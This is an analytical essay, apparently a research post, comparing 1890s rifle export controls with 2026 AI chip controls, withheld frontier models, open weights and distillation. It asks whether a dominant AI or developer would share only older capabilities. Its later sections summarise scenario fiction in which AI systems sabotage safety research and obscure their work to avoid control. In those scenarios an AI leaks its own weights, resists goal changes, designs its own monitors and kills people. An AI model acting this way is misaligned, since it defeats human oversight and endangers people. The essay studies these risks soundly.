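| 2009 | RAND, a research organisation, for the Air Force | $513 million, including the shutdown and a two-year pause |
| 2010 | Lockheed Martin, to Japanese leaders | $900 million |
| 2011 | Lockheed Martin, to the press | Less than $200 million |
| 2017 | A study for the Air Force | $10 billion |

The estimates probably cover different things, and the manufacturer had a reason to suggest a low price in 2011. Some of the $10 billion may also have been to replace outdated electronics. Still, the size of the increase supports the argument that tools and films cannot preserve everything a workforce knows.

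Gilli and Gilli's evidence on China ends in early 2019. China has since built J-20s in large numbers and shown newer stealth aircraft, so the gap has probably narrowed, though over a much longer period than Germany needed. Their argument also applies less well to simple weapons. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away. Since 2022, both sides in the Ukraine war have built cheap drones in enormous numbers.

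Rifles are not among Gilli and Gilli's cases, but the 1890s broadly support their argument. A gunsmith could take a Gras apart and see how every piece worked. Germany and Japan each had a smokeless repeater within three years of France. Samori's smiths could also copy the Gras, but they could not supply it with enough cartridges. Copying was therefore already hard for a ruler without industry, and the complexity of modern weapons has made it hard for industrial powers too.

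Exporters can also control complex weapons more effectively through the supply of spare parts. Village smiths kept Ethiopia's Remingtons firing for decades without the manufacturer's help. No F-35 customer could maintain its aircraft alone without years of preparation, and doing so would probably cost more than it wanted to pay.

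## What AI developers and governments hold back in 2026

The US government decides which AI chips American companies may sell abroad, as it does with fighter aircraft. The companies that develop AI models, the trained programs that run on those chips, decide who gets access to them. In December 2026, the chips China can legally obtain are years behind the best, while freely downloadable models are only months behind. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, knows how far ahead their unreleased models are.

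| What is withheld | From whom | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips newer than the H200 | Chinese companies | About 24 months | Shipping dates |
| All Nvidia chips, leaving only Huawei's | Chinese companies | About 48 months | Researchers' estimate |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The public, April to June 2026 | About 2 months | Release dates |
| Unreleased models | Everyone outside the company | Unknown | Company statements and unnamed staff |
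| The best models in downloadable form | Anyone who wants their own copy | About 3 to 7 months | Test scores, 2023 to early 2026 |

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, lost the right to sell its best ones to China, and it then designed weaker chips that met the limits. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes one of them, the H20, as made specially to meet those limits, so it was an export version in the same sense as the T-72M. The H20 had about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's standard H200, but its fast memory made it better at running a finished model than at training a new one.

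The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and told the company three months later that it could resume them. According to the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to allow the sales so that China would restart shipments of essential industrial materials. That reason concerned China's leverage rather than the chip's capabilities, and Samori never had such leverage over his rifle suppliers.

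The H200 was closer to a surplus rifle. American customers had been buying it since 2024 and were moving on to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in 2025, he said approved Chinese customers could buy it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, formally changed its policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It would now judge each application separately instead of presuming that it would refuse such sales.

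Chips qualified if their total processing performance was under 21,000. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 scores about 15,800. The exporter also had to show that the sale would not make any American customer wait longer, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. China could receive at most half as many of any chip as American customers had received. A separate 25 percent tariff applied as the chips passed through the United States.

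The official reason was to maintain American "technological superiority" while allowing some sales. But the 21,000 cap is fixed, like the Brussels Act's flintlock limit, so the gap will widen with every new Nvidia chip unless officials raise the cap. When the rule took effect, the H200 was one generation behind, and Nvidia had been shipping its replacement, Blackwell, for a little over a year. By December 2026, Nvidia had been shipping Blackwell for about two years and had a backlog of orders for the next generation, Rubin.

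| Chip | Computing speed (Nvidia's H100 of 2022 = 1) | Status in China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | Made for China, stopped and allowed again in 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1, with more memory | Licences possible from January 2026 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 2.5 to 3.5 | Banned |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | Made in China |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 0.5 | Made in China |

The range for the B300 comes from two articles by the research group Epoch AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates it at about 2.5 H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) rates it at seven times Huawei's Ascend 950, and the Ascend at half an H100, which implies 3.5 H100s. The higher figure probably counts arithmetic on numbers stored in very few bits, which newer chips do especially fast.

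### Beijing's refusal

Few H200s reached Chinese companies, mainly because of the Chinese government. In July 2026 the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). On the US side, Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

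The first deliveries went to Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in August. Each approved company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that several large companies had received about 10,000 each by November.

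Nvidia said it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters. If each chip sold for $25,000 to $30,000, which is a guess, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about 10,000 for each of the ten companies Washington had approved. Reuters also reported in the same story that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. Nvidia's figure can't include all of those chips, since they would have sold for only $4,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted them as sales or the 600,000 figure is wrong.

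On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. She gave no reason.

Critics of the January rule had feared a much larger trade. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Deliveries appear to have been about a thirtieth of that number. The calculation was still a fair warning about what the policy might allow, because the Council could not have counted on Beijing to turn the chips away.

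Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before Kress's announcement and was back in the post by early December. He had argued for years against giving up the Chinese market, and said that doing so was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Beijing's behaviour weakens his case. The same article quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, who thinks China would rather create demand for its own chips than depend on better American ones. If Feldgoise is right, the United States could not have kept this market for long by selling H200s.

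### Smuggled and rented chips

The legal limit describes the gap only for companies that obey it. On 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is over five times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Depending on the mix of chips and their power needs, 1.5 gigawatts might equal one to two million H100s. Huawei's entire 2026 production, about 1.5 million weaker chips, equals roughly one million H100s. This comparison slightly overstates smuggling relative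 to Huawei's production, because the smuggled chips may have arrived over several years.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, relays an estimate from the *South China Morning Post* that they had remote access to the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Technopolis News says that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips. The export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens told the publication that some of this training may have taken place in data centres outside China. A developer that rented Blackwells in Malaysia had chips as good as an American rival's, though perhaps fewer of them.

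The bureau had already said in May 2026 that exporters needed a licence to supply chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. Its guidance (2026) did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips from a foreign owner. A rule that took effect on 19 November was meant to do so. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H200s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

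The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials thought buyers there might pass them on. Muscat was a similar transit point in the rifle trade, and the signatories of the Brussels Act took 29 years to bring it into their arms-control zone. The United States took about four years after its first chip controls to cover these five countries.

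The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the existing limits on shipments. Senators of both parties wanted tighter restrictions. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the December hearing, called for the door to China to be "slammed shut". According to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, accused Huang of risking national security for profit and asked why the government had let him.

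American companies and their customers bear most of the costs. The bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, and SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business. It is too early to know how much computing power Chinese developers have lost.

### Huawei's four years

Without Nvidia's chips, Chinese developers depend mainly on Huawei. Somala and Bye estimate that in 2026 Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the performance, so their combined performance will be about 25 times lower. They put Huawei four years behind because its flagship chip is half as fast as one Nvidia first shipped in 2022, and they expect the gap to be about the same in 2030.

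By Epoch's figures, Huawei's older Ascend 910C, which joins two processors in one package, is faster than the Ascend 950. The 910C is still slower than the H100, but by less than the 950 is.

American export controls hold Huawei back because its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that feed an AI processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, but it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow from three times to nine. At the 2028 ratios, Huawei could produce only about 1 percent of Nvidia's computing power with Chinese-made memory. Even if it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would reach about 11 percent.

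Cottier and Bye tested the gap at one site, Horinger. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images and used the amount of heat these could remove to estimate how much electricity the computers used. They assumed each building held the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened. On that basis, they estimated that Horinger had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, with a range of 3 to 12 percent.

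The first Colossus opened in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. Measured by the size of its largest data centres, China was therefore a little over two years behind in November 2026. This is shorter than the four-year gap in chips because builders can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them.

SemiAnalysis has evidence that the controls hurt. It reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, delayed a model because it tried to train the model on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its services on Western hardware. But it also reports that Chinese engineers learned to get more out of each chip, such as by processing many users' requests together. The controls therefore slowed China down, but they also gave Huawei a guaranteed market.

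### Models that companies keep to themselves

The United States has no equivalent control on models. A January 2025 rule would have restricted exports of some models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can use them to run the model. The government never enforced that rule, and according to Morrison Foerster the November 2026 rule formally removed the control. Companies mostly offer hosted access, keeping the model on their own computers while customers send it requests.

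In April 2026 Anthropic said it would give only selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. These organisations would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model.

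The public therefore waited about two months for a model of that class, and it still can't use one for some requests. A company that hosts its models can answer one of a customer's questions with a new model and the next with an older one. Rifle sellers could not do this, because each rifle they sold was either a Gras or a Lebel.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence for the hacking claim. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump in exploitation supports Anthropic's caution. The unclear gain in finding flaws weakens the case for it somewhat, although attackers can also exploit flaws that other people have found. If rivals had kept to the trend, they would have caught up in about November, so the two months gave defenders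 less than a third of the head start they could have had.

#### What the unreleased models have done

Both companies have published results from models that customers could not use. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the 372 are roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error.

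Ten days later, an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. The algorithm refuted a long-standing assumption about how hard such problems are. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that no human helped the model find the core. The company's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out 24 days later.

These results are solid evidence of what the models can do, but they do not show how many months ahead the unreleased models are, because the companies chose the problems and could use as much computing power as they liked. Measuring the gap would require testing released and unreleased models on the same problems with the same amount of computing power. A company could do that privately but has little commercial reason to publish the result.

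*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control the stronger models in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training. Axios relied on insiders, who know more than outsiders but may have wanted to influence an argument inside their companies.

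OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said, as critics of secrecy also do, that a model is not safe merely because it stays inside the company. Staff still use it, and it can still escape their control or help to build its successor. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. If the pause lasts while research continues, the models available to the public will fall further behind those the company's staff can use.

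### Open-weight models

Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot later withdraw it or refuse particular requests. This makes the comparison with a rifle closer than it is for hosted models.

Epoch AI has measured how many months open-weight models take to match the test scores of leading closed models. In 2024, it found lags of 5 to 22 months across several separate tests. In October 2025, it found an average lag of about three months on an index that combines many tests. A related comparison from January 2026 found that Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023. If the lag is still between three and seven months, the best open-weight model in December 2026 is about as good as the best closed models of May to September.

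The lag may be longer in real work than on the tests, because developers know which tests the public watches and can train for them. A company that cannot sell its model on reputation has more reason to do so.

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led open-weight models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 3 December. Moonshot had offered it as a hosted model on 23 October and released the weights twelve days later, on 4 November.

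Even Moonshot held back some of its model's hacking ability. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That was still far above the previous version's 33 percent. In mid-November another Chinese company, Alibaba, launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the best American models, but did not release the weights.

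Companies that keep weights private usually cite the risk of misuse, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. They also have a commercial reason, since few customers will pay for hosted access to a model they can run themselves. Supporters of open weights reply that researchers need a copy of a model to examine it properly, and that users shouldn't depend on a company that can cut them off, a complaint F-35 buyers also make.

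### Training on a stronger model's answers

A developer that is behind can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and adjusts its own model, word by word, until that model gives those answers a high probability. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes the original version, in which the weaker model learned from the probabilities the stronger one assigned to every possible answer. Outsiders usually see only the text, which contains less information than those probabilities.

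In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek compared two ways of training a small open-weight model. Its much larger model, R1, scored 79.8 percent on a set of hard competition math problems. The small model scored 47 percent when trained by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, and 72.6 percent when trained instead on R1's worked solutions. The second method, called distillation, closed nearly four-fifths of the gap to R1 that remained after trial-and-error training.

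In an earlier and much less encouraging experiment, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained small models on answers from ChatGPT (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). Human judges thought the copies were almost as good as the original. The copies had learned ChatGPT's style and confidence, but on harder tests of knowledge and reasoning they had gained little except where the training answers covered the same kind of task.

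The two results are consistent if distillation works best where the answers contain reasoning that someone can check, as in mathematics. DeepSeek owned R1, so it could also see everything the model wrote. Many companies show customers only a summary of a hosted model's reasoning, partly to make distillation harder.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, about twenty times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used in its own distillation experiment. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its figures do not show how much their models improved as a result.

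Copying cannot start until the copier has access to the stronger model, so it can shorten the lag behind released models but not behind models a company keeps internal. This also makes it hard for outsiders to separate Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos Preview, because the same limits kept the model from both hackers and competitors.

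## Would a dominant AI system or developer share only older capabilities?

European governments sold rifles that their armies had finished with, and AI companies now keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. A company, a state or an AI system far ahead of everyone else might likewise share only what it had already surpassed. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A dominant party gains something by sharing capabilities, such as revenue, other people's dependence on it, or goodwill.
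2. Sharing its newest capabilities would endanger its lead.
3. Older capabilities cost it little to share.
4. It will therefore share capabilities about a generation behind its own.

A party counts as dominant if nobody else can supply anything nearly as good. Several writers on AI make parts of this argument, but the full version is a reconstruction, and the comparisons with rifles are inferences from the history of the arms trade.

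Even if all three premises are true, they don't determine the size of the gap. They imply that the dominant party would share something older than its best, whether by a month or by ten years. The "generation" in the conclusion comes from the rifle trade, where its length depended on how often armies rearmed.

### The premises and the rifle trade

Governments earned little from selling surplus arms, and New Zealand's officers had considered dumping theirs at sea. The goodwill was more useful, but it didn't last. Italy armed Menelik to keep him neutral while it was in conflict with Yohannes, and seven years after Yohannes died, Menelik's men were probably firing some of those rifles at Italians. Menelik also had other suppliers, so he did not come to depend on Italy.

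The Brussels Act shows that governments believed selling modern rifles would endanger them. But Mauser lost nothing if an Ottoman soldier had as good a rifle as a German soldier, and it sold the Ottomans smokeless repeaters within a few years of the first Lebel. The second premise therefore holds much better for states than for private makers. An AI company has more reason to hold back than Mauser did, because it uses its own product to compete.

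Armies gave up little by selling old rifles because they had no other use for them. An old AI model need never become surplus in this way, since storing it takes only some disk space. Running it for customers takes up chips that the company could use for research. A developer that wants to sell something weaker may do better to build a small new model that needs fewer chips, which would be more like a weaker tank made for export than a retired Snider rifle.

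The conclusion fits some buyers of rifles and not others:

| Buyers | Who could supply them | Best guns they could get in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire, 1890s | Competing makers in several countries | The newest |
| Menelik, to 1896 | Italy, then France, Russia and private dealers | About one generation behind |
| Samori, from 1892 | A few merchants, over routes that France was cutting | One generation behind, in shrinking numbers |
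| Ordinary customers in the Brussels zone, from 1892 | Traders bound by one treaty | Flintlocks, three generations behind |
| Ordinary customers under the 1919 convention | Traders bound by a stricter treaty | Nothing without official approval |

Buyers with more competing suppliers had smaller quality gaps. Their money and legal recognition also varied, so the table can't isolate the effect of competition. It does suggest that buyers with some choice of supplier were one generation behind, and that a single supplier would have left them further behind.

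### How rivals limit the gap

A customer won't pay for a model six months behind the leader's best if another company sells one that is three months behind. The leader therefore has to sell a model better than the runner-up's. If the runner-up is close behind, that means selling nearly its best model, but a leader with no rival can sell something years old, or nothing.

Two forecasts written as stories illustrate this limit. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that leads its competitors by three to nine months. OpenBrain keeps its model Agent-2 internal, officially because the model is dangerous, but also because the company wants to focus on its own research. In July 2027 its American rivals release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by selling Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than its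 internal Agent-3 and ten times cheaper.

In the story, America's allies come close to the position predicted by the argument. In August the White House gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3, to build goodwill. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a far stronger model. When a newspaper reveals this in October, the allies realise that they have been "carefully placated with glimpses of obsolete models".

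AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reruns the story with two rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. Some executives want to save their chips for research instead of serving their most expensive models to customers, but they lose the debate because the companies need revenue and investment to keep growing. By mid-2027, the public can buy agents that do a large share of software engineering. Steven, who wrote the scenario, concludes that a close race would probably put powerful models into outside hands sooner.

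These stories are evidence of how informed people reason about incentives, not of what will happen. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The second scenario uses the *AI 2027* setting, so the two are not independent.

Open-weight models, which are probably three to seven months behind in December 2026, limit the gap in the same way. They would still limit it for a while if one company pulled far ahead, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The limit would weaken as the downloaded models aged, unless somebody kept releasing better ones.

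### Access that the owner can withdraw

In 1893 Italy could stop sending Menelik rifles, but he could still use the ones he had. The owner of a hosted model can cut off a customer at once, and can also train the model to refuse particular requests, so the customer may never be able to use it against its owner. Hosted access therefore gives a buyer less security than an old rifle did, even when the model is new.

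An owner who can withdraw access to its models takes a smaller risk by sharing the newest, which weakens the case for sharing only older ones. In the AI Futures Project story, the United States offers other governments its strongest model, which is far better than the one the public can buy, and a share of 15 percent of its AI computing power. In return, they must let American inspectors into their large data centres. Over a dozen countries refuse, and many governments think the offer would leave them dependent on Washington. They start using a rival model that they can run on their own computers.

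A model's weights are riskier to share than any rifle, because a thief who copies them can run as many copies as his chips allow, whereas a soldier who captured a Lebel had only one rifle. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese hackers copy Agent-2 in under two hours. Six months later, China is still advancing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips and so can't use the model as widely.

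A dominant AI system or developer might not need customers. Mauser's factories stood idle without orders, whereas an AI developer can use spare chips to develop its next model. In the AI Futures Project story, only 13 percent of the world's AI computing power serves outside users by the end of 2027. If a developer expects to gain more from its own research than from sales, the first premise is much weaker, and the developer would probably share less of both its older and newer capabilities.

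The weaker side also should not expect its opponent to hold back its best AI systems, the way Italy held back its Carcano rifles at Adwa. A developer might use a less capable model for routine requests to save computing power, much as Italy wanted to save on cartridges. But the developer could switch to its best model in seconds, while Baratieri could not have rearmed his men on the morning of the battle.

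A developer could also share the benefits of its newest model without sharing the model itself. According to *消息称两大AI巨头员工拉响警报* (2026), a report by the Chinese news service 财联社 on staff fears at Anthropic and OpenAI, some insiders want to keep the most advanced models inside the companies and give outsiders limited access through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. Customers might then benefit from the newest model without being able to use it for their own purposes.

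A dominant company or state would therefore most likely share its AI in tiers. Trusted governments would get something close to the best, paying customers would get a smaller model or a product, and opponents would get nothing. This is an inference, but the Brussels Act worked in much the same way, with separate rules for governments and ordinary customers.

### What a six-month lag is worth

AI models improve much faster than rifles did, so a short delay in sharing them matters more. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and reports that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours.

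If horizons double every T months, a model L months behind handles tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(L/T). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lag gives a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. The last column uses the slower rate in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a doubling every 130.8 days (about 4.3 months).

| Lag | Shorter by a factor of (3.6-month doubling) | Task length, if the newest model manages 27 hours | Shorter by a factor of (4.3-month doubling) |
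|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 22 hours | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours | 2.6 |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours | 6.9 |

A user a year behind would have a model that can do a morning's work, while the owner's could do more than three days' work. The Lebel rifle of 1886 fired about 2.7 times as fast in trials as the Martini-Henry, which British troops first received in 1871. The length of tasks AI can do grows by that factor in a little over five months. Shots per minute and hours of work are too different for an exact comparison, but the same delay clearly puts an AI user much further behind than it put a ruler buying rifles.

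The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would put the factor for a one-year lag between about 8 and 13. The individual horizons are less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but such an error would affect old and new models alike and so would not change the ratio between them much. The reanalysis did not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could make the doubling time wrong.

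The meaning of a tenfold difference in task length is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, multiplying task length by the same factor raised difficulty by about the same amount. All the lengths in the table are above that range, so the table's factors are a reasonable guide to difficulty if the pattern holds for tasks that take days.

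A more serious objection is that the tests overstate every model's ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with figures for real work inside AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI reported and 41 times those Google reported. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend. If real ability grows more slowly, a year's delay leaves the user less than tenfold behind.

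A user with last year's model loses little on tasks that the newest model can't do either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the results useful.

But the pace may be rising because AI models, unlike rifles, help to build their successors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a report on Anthropic in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the gain probably came from AI doing AI research, but it had no decisive evidence of the cause, according to *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026).

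Doubling the pace of progress squares the ratio between the newest and older models' horizons for any given lag. If horizons doubled every 1.8 months, a six-month lag would mean a 10-fold gap instead of a 3.2-fold one. The owner of the newest model would also use it for research while everyone else worked with an older one. The second premise is stronger for AI than it was for rifles, because sharing a new model would give rivals a better tool for building the next one.

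### An AI system with aims of its own

An AI system might become dominant and pursue aims its makers did not intend. Money would matter to it only as a means. It would gain more from computing power, allies and the trust of people who could switch it off, so it would have reason to share a great deal at first.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's model Agent-5 secretly works for itself. At first only senior officials and military leaders can talk to it directly, while a wider group gets smaller AIs and software it has designed. Within a few months those officials feel they could hardly work without it. In 2028 the company releases Agent-5 to the public, and cures for diseases and generous incomes follow. In 2030 its successor kills almost everyone because people are in the way of its factories.

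This story contradicts the conclusion that a dominant party shares only older capabilities. The AI in the story gives its newest version to the people with the most power over it, because their reliance on it serves its purposes. It holds back knowledge instead. Its predecessor, Agent-4, gives confusing explanations of its research because a clear account might help people control it.

An AI might even release its own weights. In the AI Futures Project story, the American government shuts down Agent-4, which had already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Agent-4 then leaks its weights online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to help them keep up with the United States. It loses little by sharing itself because it has learned to prevent anyone from changing its goals, and it can refuse any work that would harm its plans.

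The two stories point to a difference between rifles and AI systems that is missing from the original argument. A rifle fires for whoever holds it, so a government that sold its best rifles strengthened the buyer. A copy of an AI with its own aims may keep serving those aims wherever it runs, so sharing the newest version would extend the AI's reach. Such a system would have reason to withhold tools that their new owners would control, such as a method for inspecting its goals. This inference depends on copies sharing and keeping the same aims, a premise of the stories that nobody has shown to hold for real systems.

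By the same logic, an AI that no longer needed people would have no reason to share anything. An AI that cared about people would behave differently, but it might also hold back dangerous capabilities, as a cautious company does. An observer who saw only weaker tools being shared could not tell whether the motive was self-interest or concern for people. Historians have a similar problem judging the motives behind the Brussels Act.

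The AI risk paper *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with the British colonisation of Australia, where settlers took the land and ignored Aboriginal institutions. For a dominant AI, Australia is in one respect a closer comparison than Ethiopia. Menelik could turn to France when Italy cut him off, but Aboriginal peoples had no rival empire nearby to buy weapons from.

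### Would an older generation protect the weaker side?

The best case for older capabilities is that a defender may need much less ability than the attacker to avoid defeat. Sudanese battalions at Omdurman stopped the Mahdist charge with Martini-Henrys. Menelik won at Adwa with mostly older rifles and far more men. A country with last year's model could still use it to repair software, plan supplies and advise officials. If the country had the weights, nobody else could switch the model off.

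An older AI might also help people monitor a newer one. In *AI 2027*, the company uses Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, which is one generation newer. Agent-3 notices that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. This and other signs persuade some of the company's researchers that Agent-4 is working against them.

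The weaker side might also deter an attack by threatening damage. In the AI Futures Project story, an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and the United States later agrees to a treaty limiting AI. But the threat that leads the United States to negotiate comes largely from Agent-4 and a Chinese AI, which are close to the frontier, so the story is weak evidence for the value of older models.

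These examples are an imperfect guide to AI because Menelik could make up for older rifles with more men. Lanchester's square law gives a rough idea of how many he might have needed. Under it, an army whose weapons are a tenth as effective needs about 3.2 times as many soldiers to break even. With AI, copies of a model take the place of soldiers, and the number of copies depends on chips. In the scenario *AI 2027*, American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and China has 10 percent. A country in China's position would have weaker models and fewer copies of them, so it could not make up for quality with numbers as Menelik did.

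Monitoring with an older model also stops working in the story. A committee weighs the evidence against Agent-4 and votes 6–4 to keep using it. By the time Agent-5 arrives, Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete, and Agent-4, the only one recent enough to understand Agent-5, is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system.

Sharing can leave weaker parties worse off if the dominant party shares unevenly. Italy armed Menelik against Yohannes, and France gave repeating rifles to Samori's enemy Tiéba. A dominant company or state could do the same by offering a newer AI model to one of two rivals. The rivals would then fear each other more than the supplier.

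Surplus rifles became more useful once rifle design slowed after about 1898, and older AI models would likewise protect their users better if AI progress slowed. As of late 2026, AI progress mostly does not appear to be slowing, although Naam's figures suggest that progress on real work is slower than the benchmarks imply.

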